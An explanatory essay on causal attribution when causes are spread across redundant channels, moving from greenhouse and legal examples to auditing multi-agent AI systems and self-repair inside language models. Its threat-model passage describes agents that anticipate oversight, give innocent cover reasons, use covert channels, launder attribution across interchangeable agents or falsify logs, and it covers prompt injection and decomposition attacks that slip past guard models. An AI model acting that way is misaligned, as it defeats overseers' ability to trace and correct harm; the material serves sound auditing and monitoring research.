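# Detecting a cause that has been spread across many channels

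## Causes, components and removal tests

Causal attribution means finding out, after an event, which earlier things caused it. Air-crash investigators, courts, epidemiologists and programmers hunting a bug all do it, and most of them ask whether the event would have happened anyway if one particular thing had been absent. This test works well when one thing made the difference, but badly when a single system has acted through many devices, programs or people at once, because removing any one of them may not prevent the outcome. AI agents have turned this old puzzle of philosophy and tort law into an engineering problem. These agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by calling tools and sending each other messages.

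Suppose a greenhouse's roof vent opens on a frosty night, and by morning the crop is dead. Five devices can send an "open" signal to the vent's motor: a thermostat, a humidity controller, a carbon dioxide sensor, a timer, and a gateway that passes on commands from the grower's phone. One farm-management program writes the settings for all five. The log records an "open" signal from each device shortly after 2 a.m.

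Each device is a component, which is anything an investigator can include in or remove from a test, including a software agent, a single message or a person's action. The wire from the timer to the motor is a channel, a physical or digital route by which influence reaches the outcome. If the signals did start in the management program, that program is the source. The easiest test for the grower is to unplug one device, re-create the night and watch the vent. This is a removal test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the component.

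### The but-for test

Lawyers call the standard form of this comparison the but-for test, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law set a twenty-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough. Where the drug could not have killed on its own, the prosecution must show that the victim would have lived but for taking it. The Court compared this to baseball, where a leadoff home run explains a 1–0 win but not a 5–2 win. A drug that kills only in combination with other causes still meets the test if the victim would have lived without it.

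Justice Neil Gorsuch, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), summarized the procedure as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He added that events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, the crash may have needed both mistakes. An event can also have no but-for cause among the suspects, as when several causes are each sufficient alone. The *Burrage* justices declined to rule on such causes because nobody had shown that the heroin was one. The greenhouse is a case of this kind if any single signal opens the vent.

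### Intervening on a component

Structural causal models give a precise meaning to "removing" a component. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes such a model as a set of variables with equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the rest. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and solve the system again, leaving every other equation unchanged. If the model has no feedback loops, there is exactly one solution.

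In the greenhouse example, the frost (F) and the program's order to open (M) are set outside the model. Let D₁ to D₅ equal 1 when the corresponding device signals "open", and suppose each device does so exactly when the program orders it, so that Dᵢ = M. Some rule determines the state of the vent, O, from the five signals. The crop dies when the vent is open (O = 1) and there is frost (F = 1). Removing the timer means replacing D₄ = M with D₄ = 0. The program's order and the other four signals stay at 1.

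This differs from looking up the nights when the timer was silent. On those nights M was 0, so all five devices were silent and the vent stayed shut. The timer and vent would match perfectly in the log even if the timer's wire were connected to nothing. Dawid and Musio (2021) give a medical example in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. If a doctor gives one treatment mostly to sicker patients, a plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the sickness.

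In this notation X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both really occurred and setting X to some other value makes the outcome go away. (Halpern's main interest is a wider notion, the actual cause, which lets the investigator hold some other facts fixed while changing the candidate.) Real devices and agents are noisy, though, so a yes-or-no answer is often too coarse. The removal effect of a set S of components is a graded version:

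v(S) = P(outcome) − P(outcome when S is removed)

S may contain one component (a single removal) or several (a joint removal). *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, would estimate v by replaying the recorded episode many times with S suppressed. A faithful replay with nothing removed nearly always reproduces the harm, so the first term is close to 1 and v(S) is roughly the chance that removing S would have prevented the harm. If the vent still opens in 70 of 100 replays without the timer, v is about 0.3.

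The formula leaves some choices open, including what replaces the removed component. In HANSARD, the rest of the system receives nothing in its place, not even an error message, and every other agent can still react. Suppose that only the timer signalled that night, but that the gateway has a standing rule to signal whenever the timer does not. Removing the timer would then change nothing at the vent, because the gateway would signal instead, even though it was the timer's signal that opened the vent.

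The outcome also needs to be specified precisely. Dawid and Musio discuss the case of a woman, Juanita, who took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. One can ask whether she developed it because she took the drug at all, because she took 80 mg rather than 40, or because she took it for three years rather than two. Each question requires comparing what happened with a different hypothetical case. The grower has the same problem. Removing the timer might delay the vent's opening by ten minutes, so that the event "the vent opened at 02:10" would not occur but the tomatoes would still be lost.

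### How the signals combine

The result of a removal test depends on how the motor combines the signals. Suppose all five devices signalled "open" and a removed device counts as silent.

| The vent opens if… | v for a single removal | Joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| all five signal | 1 for every device | any group prevents the opening |
| at least one signals | 0 for every device | only removing all five prevents it |
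| at least three signal | 0 for every device | any three prevent it, no two do |
| a weighted sum reaches 5 (timer counts 3, the others 1 each) | 1 for the timer, 0 for the others | any three of the others also prevent it |
| an odd number signal (parity) | 1 for every device | removing two has no effect, removing three prevents it |

A grower who removes one signal at a time will find five but-for causes when every signal is needed, but none when one or three signals are enough, even though the signals are the whole reason the vent opened in both cases. When single removals find no cause, a more useful number is the size of the blocking set, the smallest set of components whose joint removal prevents the outcome. That set contains five devices when any one signal is enough, and three under the three-of-five rule. Under the parity rule, where an odd number of signals opens the vent, removing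 more devices can bring the harm back. Removing one device prevents the vent from opening, but removing two leaves three signals and the vent opens, so an investigator who began by removing pairs would wrongly rule out every device.

The zeros in the three-of-five row are also specific to that night. If only three devices had signalled, each would have been decisive.

### One night and many nights

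Averaging over many nights can therefore give a quite different result from testing one night. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains influence in terms of voting. A voter is pivotal if changing that one vote changes the result, and a voter's influence is the fraction of all possible vote patterns in which the voter is pivotal. Five devices have 32 possible patterns. When every signal is needed, a device is pivotal in only the two patterns where the other four all signal, so its influence is 1/16. When any signal is enough, a device is pivotal only if the other four are all silent, so its influence is also 1/16. The two rules therefore have the same average influence, even though they gave opposite results on the frosty night. Under the three-of-five rule, each device has an influence of 3/8, six times as high, but none of them was decisive that night.

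Dawid and Musio call the question about average effects "effects of causes" and the question about a single case "causes of effects". In their example, more than three thousand women sued over diabetes they blamed on Lipitor, and had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it did so in the individual case. The court thought the general claim arguable only at the 80 mg dose and found no proof of the specific claim in either of the two test cases. Dawid and Musio argue that experiments can answer the general question without appeal to counterfactuals, but that the specific question requires them. Even though we know that Juanita took the drug and fell ill, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. The probability of causation is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the exposure, given that both occurred. The data usually narrow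 this probability only to a range.

Even when a drug has a small average effect, it is sometimes possible to be certain that it caused a particular death. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) describes a hypothetical lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a trial that assigned people to take the drug or not, 16 of every 1,000 people on it died, against 14 of every 1,000 off it, a small difference that the manufacturer could cite in its defence. Among people free to choose, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. If these two groups make up the whole population of 2,000 people, the trial implies that 28 of them would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, which means that, sampling error aside, the drug killed Mr. A.

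*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines lung cancer in workers exposed to asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever protects anyone and no hidden factor distorts the rates, then for a worker with both exposures and cancer, there is an 85% probability that smoking was a but-for cause and a 79% probability that asbestos was. These probabilities add up to 164%, so they cannot serve as shares of responsibility.

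Knowing the worker's causal type would settle the individual case. In a "synergistic" case the cancer needs both exposures, just as the vent needs every signal, while in a "parallel" case either exposure is enough. The bounds that Luo and colleagues use put the synergistic type at between 67% and 79% of such cases and the parallel type at between 0 and 12%, and the four rates cannot narrow these ranges any further. Unlike the epidemiologist, the grower can inspect the wiring.

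### Who did it and who answers for it

Even when the cause is fully known, the grower must still work out whom to bill. Sardianos and colleagues distinguish between what happened, what caused it, and who is answerable, and each question needs its own standard of evidence. A log may show that the gateway signalled at 02:10 without showing what caused the signal or who is answerable for it.

Chains of delegation make the gap obvious. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent hands a task to another, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request, so an investigator who stops at the second agent will miss the one that delegated the task. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026)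 distinguish failing to find the agent that caused an outcome from failing to connect that agent to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Shared accounts are a common cause of the second failure. If the grower, her manager and a contractor all use one login for the gateway, she can identify the device and still not know whose command it carried.

Causing something is also different from being liable for it. Criminal law generally requires a legal (or "proximate") cause as well as an actual one, as the justices noted in *Burrage*, and their baseball example shows why. The league's decision to schedule the game was also necessary for the 1–0 win, but people don't credit the league with winning. Sardianos and colleagues propose judging a principal's accountability by what it could have foreseen and whether it could have intervened.

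Designers disagree about what an auditor can conclude from a negative result. *AUDITA* (2026), another auditing design, tests whether a party's messages took part in producing the outcome, then grades how far the outcome depended on them. If it finds no qualifying cause among those messages, it gives a grade of zero and explicitly states that the party is exonerated. Sardianos and colleagues let an auditor say only that a search up to a certain size found nothing. Their wording is safer, particularly since *AUDITA* describes missing a cause as the way its engine fails.

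### Attribution laundering

A source that knows how removal tests work has a reason to make them come out negative. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading an act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. If one signal is enough to open the vent and the management program sends five through separate devices, the vent still opens when any one device is removed, so the test comes out negative for each device.

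HANSARD's threat model has three kinds of adversary. An external attacker plants instructions in material that agents read, such as a web page, a tool's description or stored memory, but leaves the logging equipment alone. In the greenhouse, this could be a doctored weather bulletin. An anticipating agent knows that someone is watching now and will reconstruct events later, so it offers innocent reasons for what it does and works through harmless-looking intermediaries or covert channels. HANSARD rates laundering as this agent's most effective strategy. A colluding recorder controls part of the logging and can drop, reorder or invent entries. To detect laundering, HANSARD proposes a synergy residual, which compares the effect of removing all the agents at once with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. HANSARD is so far only a design, and the residual has not yet been calibrated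 on real cases.

They also concede that single removals give the same zeros for ordinary engineering redundancy as for a laundered act. Aircraft, for example, carry three control computers that vote, so that losing one changes nothing. Redundancy for the sake of availability is "laundering-shaped by construction", in the words of Sardianos and colleagues, and an alarm that responds only to the shape will either overwhelm its operators or, if the threshold is set high enough to prevent that, never go off. The same shape can also arise without design. Reid and colleagues describe "diffuse causation", in which harm results from many individually reasonable actions and an investigator can name only the whole set of participants.

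Removal tests cannot distinguish these cases, because v(S) depends on the signals and the rule that combines them, and neither includes intent. The evidence has to come from the history of the arrangement, such as whether the installer's plans already showed five routes to the motor or the management program added two of them in the week before the frost. HANSARD proposes that whoever deploys a system seal a list of its known channels before it starts running. An investigator could then check a suspicious route against the list, though a listed route can still carry a laundered act.

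## Redundant components

When any one of the five signals is enough to open the greenhouse vent, removing them one at a time reveals no cause. The vent's state is the maximum of the signals, O = max(D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅), so if all five are 1, setting up to four of them to 0 still leaves O at 1. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

The gateway that signals only when the timer is silent gives the same zeros for a different reason. This is standby redundancy, in which a backup acts only if the first component is missing, whereas in simultaneous redundancy all the components act at once. A good attribution method should distinguish the two and, in the standby case, identify the timer as the cause.

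Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts and prevents another from having its effect. In the standard example, which Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Billy's throw is a backup that had already started but came too late. The greenhouse equivalent would be a motor that latches on the first signal it receives, so a second signal half a second later changes nothing.

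### The modified definition of an actual cause

Halpern keeps the but-for test, but lets the investigator freeze some other variables while running it. Under his modified definition, a candidate (one variable or several, with their actual values) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding W at its actual values and changing the candidate makes the outcome go away.
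3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The set W, its actual values and the changed value of the candidate together form a witness. If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. The investigator may freeze the variables in W only at their actual values.

In the standby arrangement, the timer signals when the program orders it, so T = M. The gateway signals only if the program has given the order and the timer is silent, so G = 1 when M = 1 and T = 0. The vent opens if either signals. On the night of the frost M = 1, so T = 1, G = 0 and the vent opened. Setting T to 0 switches G to 1, and the vent still opens. But if the grower also holds G at 0, its actual value, the vent stays shut. The timer's signal is therefore an actual cause, and the gateway held at G = 0 is the witness. The gateway's silence is not a cause, because the vent would still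 have opened if the gateway had signalled.

When all five devices are signalling, freezing any of the others at 1 keeps the vent open, so no single device or group of up to four meets the second condition. The whole set of five meets it with W empty, and also meets the third condition because no smaller set meets the second. The set is therefore the cause, and each device is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. He gets the same result for a forest fire when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start it.

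If the only variables in the bottle example are the two throws and the shattering, the equations have the same form as those of the forest fire and don't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, so the investigator can hold that fact fixed, remove Suzy's throw, and find that the bottle stays intact. For the latching motor, the grower needs a record of which signal moved the motor as well as a log of the signals sent.

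Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on the choice of variables, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Halpern splits the forest fire into three mechanisms: lightning alone, match alone, and both together. The first two did not operate, so an investigator can hold them inactive, and removing the lightning then prevents the fire. This makes the lightning a cause in its own right, and the same reasoning applies to the match. If the model includes only the variable for "match alone", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, since a modeller who includes a mechanism presumably cares about it. It is more of a problem in a dispute, because each side can pick the variables that suit it.

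Sardianos and colleagues turn the freezing step into a replay test for groups of AI agents. They pin a set W of events at their recorded values and compare replays with and without the candidate X:

v_W(X) = P(outcome with W pinned) − P(outcome with W pinned and X removed)

The timer's effect is about 0 when the gateway is free to react and about 1 when the replay holds the gateway silent. X counts as a cause if the lower end of the 95% interval exceeds a threshold, which the investigator must state with the finding. When five devices all signalled, no choice of W raises any single device's effect above 0, so the investigator has to remove them together.

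Freezing can also identify a cause where people see none. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, and the man survives. If the investigator freezes the poison and removes the antidote, the man dies, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of his survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern's remedy is to reject witnesses that describe an abnormal situation, such as the assassin poisoning the coffee when it contains no antidote. But the witness that identified the timer was also abnormal, because in it a gateway stayed silent against its own standing rule. Someone applying the remedy must therefore judge which abnormalities matter, because the equations do not determine this.

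### What the original definition allowed

Halpern and Judea Pearl's original definition, from 2001, let the investigator set other variables to values they never had. To test the thermostat, the investigator could suppose that the other four devices sent no signal. Whether the vent opened would then depend on the thermostat, so its signal counts as a cause. The same argument applies to each of the other four devices.

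This freedom must be limited, or Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle. The original definition therefore also requires that, with the candidate at its actual value, the outcome still occurs in the imagined situation, even after the investigator restores any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw seems decisive, but in reality his rock never hit the bottle. Once the investigator restores that fact, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw does not count as a cause.

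The original clause was too weak. Suppose a prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it allows us to suppose that B shot and C did not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the clause in 2005 to exclude A. The modified definition excludes A more simply, because it does not allow us to suppose that B shot.

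Halpern compares the definitions using a case in which two companies pollute a river and kill the fish. One dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and the other dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, each is a cause under the original definition, but under the modified one only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition. Under the original definition, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. The smaller company's status would then depend on what the larger one could have dumped but didn't. However, Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the smaller company as a contributing cause.

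For plain overdetermination, the choice between the original and modified definitions matters less than it seems. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one. But the modified definition distinguishes two arrangements that the original treats alike. Under the modified definition, each device is a cause by itself if the vent needs all five signals, but only part of a cause if the vent needs just one.

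### Grading the parts

Whether a component is part of a cause is still a yes-or-no matter, which doesn't reflect how much redundancy there was. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first proposed in 2004) gives each component a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with elections. In a 6–5 vote, every voter on the winning side is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

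When all five greenhouse devices signal and the vent needs only one signal, a device becomes decisive only if the other four stop signalling, so k = 4 and each device's grade is 1/5. If the vent needs three signals, two of the others must stop, leaving exactly three, so k = 2 and each grade is 1/3. In general, if n devices signal and the vent needs m of them, the smallest blocking set has n − m + 1 members, and each active device's grade is 1 divided by that size, or 1/(n − m + 1).

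These grades need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. Five grades of 1/5 add up to 1, but five grades of 1/3 add up to 5/3. The Shapley value, a different measure, divides up a fixed total. A grade also falls as redundancy rises, so a source that adds more interchangeable devices lowers the grade of each one, even though the source contributes just as much to the outcome.

Designers disagree about how to grade standby redundancy. *AUDITA* uses 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the cause and W the set of frozen variables. With simultaneous redundancy W is empty, so the formula gives the same 1/5 and 1/3 as before. The standby timer gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 because the investigator had to freeze the gateway. One of two devices that both signalled would get the same grade, although here the timer acted alone. Sardianos and colleagues object that k counts variables moved away from their actual values,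 and a frozen variable has not moved. Since k would then always be 0, they drop the degree of responsibility and report the number of frozen agents separately. Their practice seems safer, because that number describes how much backup there was, and a reader could easily mistake the grade of 1/2 for half the responsibility.

Both approaches assume that the investigator knows the rule. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations an agent considers possible. In Chockler's example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

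### How hard the search is

Finding a witness means choosing which variables to freeze, and each additional variable doubles the number of possible choices. With twenty other components, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or just over a million. Computer scientists have worked out the problem's worst-case difficulty, which depends on the definition of causation.

Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete for a single component under the modified definition. A problem is in NP if proposed evidence for a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, even if finding that evidence takes a long time. Here the evidence is a witness, and checking it takes one run of the model. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in NP, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance of such a problem.

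Halpern's proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with any logical formula φ about n switches. Each switch copies a master switch, and a lamp lights only if the master is on and φ is true. Everything is currently off. The master's being off caused the lamp to be off if turning the master on, while freezing some of the switches at "off", would light the lamp. That happens exactly when some pattern of switches makes φ true, so anyone who could always answer the causal question quickly could also quickly tell whether any such formula can be made true.

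If the candidate is a set of components, the investigator must also show that no smaller part of it would suffice. This is a co-NP problem, since one counterexample is enough to prove the answer is no. Checking both conditions together is D₁ᵖ-complete. The problem is harder still under the original definition (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because each imagined situation must pass a test for every way of restoring the remaining variables. Under the 2005 version it is D₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it combines a Σ₂ᵖ problem with the complement of one.

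An investigator can therefore confirm a cause easily once it is found, but it is hard to establish that there is none. HANSARD freezes at most three components at a time, which for twenty components cuts the million sets to 1,351, and it states this limit in any negative finding. *AUDITA* searches every combination, but only among the messages that its record links to the outcome. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. Structure can help even more. If removing extra devices can never bring the harm back, the grower can confirm that all five are necessary to the blocking set by testing the five groups of four. Without that assumption, the grower would have to rule out all thirty smaller groups.

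### Self-repair in neural networks

Researchers who study how language models work internally face the same problem, even though they know every equation and can rerun the system as often as they like. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. The model uses that total to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next word. To find out what a layer does, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its output on some other text.

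McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers of a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the total effect on the top word's logit by letting later layers recompute after the ablation, and the direct effect by keeping everything else at its original value. These tests correspond to removing the timer with the gateway free and with the gateway frozen. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger, since losing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. Later attention layers, which carry information between words, increased their contribution, and some late layers that normally push the top word's logit down pushed less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

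Dropout, a training method that switches parts of a network off at random, was an earlier explanation for such backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because their model had backups despite being trained without dropout. They also asked whether the layer that acted in the intact network or the layers that took over after the ablation are responsible for the output, and suggested using the theory of actual causes to answer this. Under the modified definition, a layer would be a cause if it was decisive with the later layers frozen.

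The best-documented backup is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. Three attention heads (subunits of the attention layers) write the name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) found that removing all three cut the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing these eight at their original outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

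Gong and colleagues also proved that no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method measures how much a component's removal effect grows once a known set S is gone. In the notation used for the greenhouse, the idea is

growth of u = [v(S and u together) − v(S)] − v(u)

For the standby gateway, with S as the timer, growth is (1 − 0) − 0 = 1. On GPT-2, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. However, the analyst has to supply S, and with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. Growth is also 1 for two devices that both signalled, so distinguishing standby from simultaneous redundancy requires the record of what each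 component did in the intact run.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this is not backup. If the motor pushes the vent open with a force of 10, and a spring pushes back with 60% of whatever force the motor applies, the net force is 4. Cutting the motor therefore removes only 4, which looks as if a backup had supplied the other 6. In fact, the spring was opposing the motor and stopped pushing back when the motor was cut.

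Complete ablation cannot distinguish a backup, which should switch on only when the signal gets weak enough, from a counterweight, which should offset any change in the signal in proportion to its size. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect. They then weakened the signal in those neurons step by step until it became the signal for the opposite answer. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The evidence covers only one task and one word of output, and the response levels off past full reversal.

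Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The correction grows and shrinks almost in proportion to the earlier layer's output. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer supplied some of the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that this may be a separate mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both responses in one model. As the model's first ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, the backup response grew while the strength of the suppressing heads fell almost to zero.

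Standing counterweights seem to explain a good part of self-repair, though true spares may also occur. Even GPT-2's backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. Freezing the later components doesn't distinguish counterweights from spares. Holding the spring at its original force while cutting the motor reveals the full 10, just as freezing the gateway reveals the timer. The test detects that something downstream reacted, but the investigator needs graded removals to find out how.

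### Telling "all" from "any"

An investigator can also run the test in the other direction, by starting with everything silent and adding one component. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine the two directions to sort the connections inside a model into three types. In an AND gate every input is necessary, in an OR gate any input is enough, and in an ADDER each input contributes its own amount. They showed that removing inputs from a working run finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that restoring inputs to a corrupted run does the reverse, and that both find ADDERs. Applied to the greenhouse, with an additive rule for comparison, the tests give:

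| Rule | Remove one of five active signals | Add one signal to five silent devices | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five necessary | vent shuts | no change | AND |
| any one enough | no change | vent opens | OR |
| each opens the vent by a fifth | closes by a fifth | opens by a fifth | ADDER |
| any three enough | no change | no change | missed |

In GPT-2 small, removing one input of an OR gate changed little, as predicted. The inputs of OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, which suggests that they were interchangeable. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. The sorting depends on how many connections the researcher keeps from each direction. If one list is much longer than the other, ADDER connections are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues keep the lists about equally long.

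The scheme does not cover the three-of-five rule. Removing one of five signals leaves four, which is still enough, and adding one when none are present gives too few. Both tests are therefore negative for every device, and an investigator who relied on them would discard all five as irrelevant. To detect the rule, the grower has to remove or add three signals at a time.

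## Many small contributions

The three-of-five rule is harder to investigate when it becomes sixty of a hundred. Suppose the farm-management program also serves 100 neighbouring farms, each with an irrigation valve on a shared water main. Each open valve draws one unit of water, and the main loses pressure if 60 or more are open. One night all 100 are open, a barn catches fire and the hydrant runs dry. Watering at night is ordinary and lawful, and the harm comes from the number of valves open at once.

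The blocking set has 100 − 60 + 1 = 41 members, by the same formula as for the greenhouse devices, so the removal effect is 0 for every group of up to 40 valves and 1 for every larger group. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ groups of 41, and any of them can be the blocking set because the valves are interchangeable. Under Halpern's modified definition, each of these groups is an actual cause, and each valve is part of a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/41.

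Suppose an ageing pump that may trip under load replaces the threshold. With all the valves open, the pump trips on half of such nights, and shutting any one valve lowers that chance by one percentage point. A single removal then has an effect, v = 0.01, though it takes many replays to detect, whereas in the threshold case no number of single-removal replays would find anything.

A threshold can also produce small probabilities if the total varies. Suppose each of the other 99 valves has a 60% chance of being open. Exactly 59 of them will be open about 8% of the time, and on those nights the hundredth valve determines whether the threshold is reached. If each has a 90% chance of being open, the chance that exactly 59 are open is less than one in a trillion.

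### How many replays a small effect needs

To measure one valve's effect on the pump, an investigator compares two sets of replays, or arms, one with everything intact and one with the valve shut. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true chances of failure in the two arms, δ the difference between them, and n the number of replays in each arm. The observed difference varies by chance around δ, with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

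At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, so that a valve with no effect triggers a false positive in only one test in twenty. Finding a real effect four times out of five (80% power) requires a further margin of 0.84 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.49, n is about 39,000 replays per arm. Testing all 100 valves separately would take about 3.9 million. Even if no valve had any effect, about five would still look like causes by chance. A stricter significance level of 0.05% for each valve would prevent most of these false positives, but would require about 93,000 replays per arm.

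Smaller tests can mislead in the other direction. With 1,000 replays per arm, the 95% interval around the measured difference extends about 4.4 percentage points each way. An investigator could test every valve this way, find nothing, and still be unable to rule out that the valves together caused every failure.

If the effects add, removing m valves together multiplies δ by m. Because δ is squared, this divides the number of replays by about m².

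| Valves shut together | Chance of failure | Replays per arm (formula) | Replays per arm (m² rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| 10 | 40% | 385 | 392 |
| 25 | 25% | 55 | 63 |
| 50 | 0% | 8 | 16 |

The last row is a rough estimate because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution of errors, a poor approximation for so few replays. Fisher's exact test avoids this assumption and requires 12 replays per arm. By either estimate, a few dozen replays are enough.

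The calculation assumes that the replays are faithful and independent, that the effects add, and that the starting probability is near one half, where chance variation is greatest. If the intact replay reproduced the harm every time, about 800 replays per arm would be enough to detect a drop of one percentage point.

The assumption that effects add matters more. Suppose instead that each of the 100 valves has its own independent 0.69% chance of tripping the pump, so the total risk is again 50%. Removing one valve now lowers the risk by only 0.35 points and takes about 324,000 replays per arm to detect, while removing 50 lowers it by 21 points and takes 84 replays per arm. In this case, grouping reduces the replays needed by even more than the m² rule predicts. The rule is useless when there is a sharp threshold, as with the water main.

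### Knowing which helpers belong together

These savings depend on choosing the right group. Suppose the 100 valves that load the pump are scattered among 10,000 on the network. A random group of 50 would contain 0.5 relevant valves on average, and detecting its half-point effect would take about 157,000 replays per arm, more than testing a single known valve. A group may also include a component that was reducing the harm, which hides part of the effect.

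The grower can look up which valves the program controls, but a company that serves an AI model to millions of accounts has no list of which ones are working together. This matters when someone splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Detectors for these attacks recognise patterns and don't run removal tests, so they can identify a candidate group but can't show that it caused anything.

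A single fragment of a harmful task gives a detector little evidence of harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, each divided into subtasks. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign when given each one separately.

### Fragments from one conversation or one user

The grouping problem disappears if all the fragments arrive in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated conversations in which an AI agent carried out a divided task. They allowed false alarms on at most 10% of benign conversations. One model used as the monitor caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it read only the current message, and 96% when it read everything so far.

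The monitors were much worse at detecting when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The best set-up produced a well-timed first flag in only half of the divided tasks, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Most of the monitor models also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

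A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for a real service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, even if the monitor caught 96% of the harmful ones.

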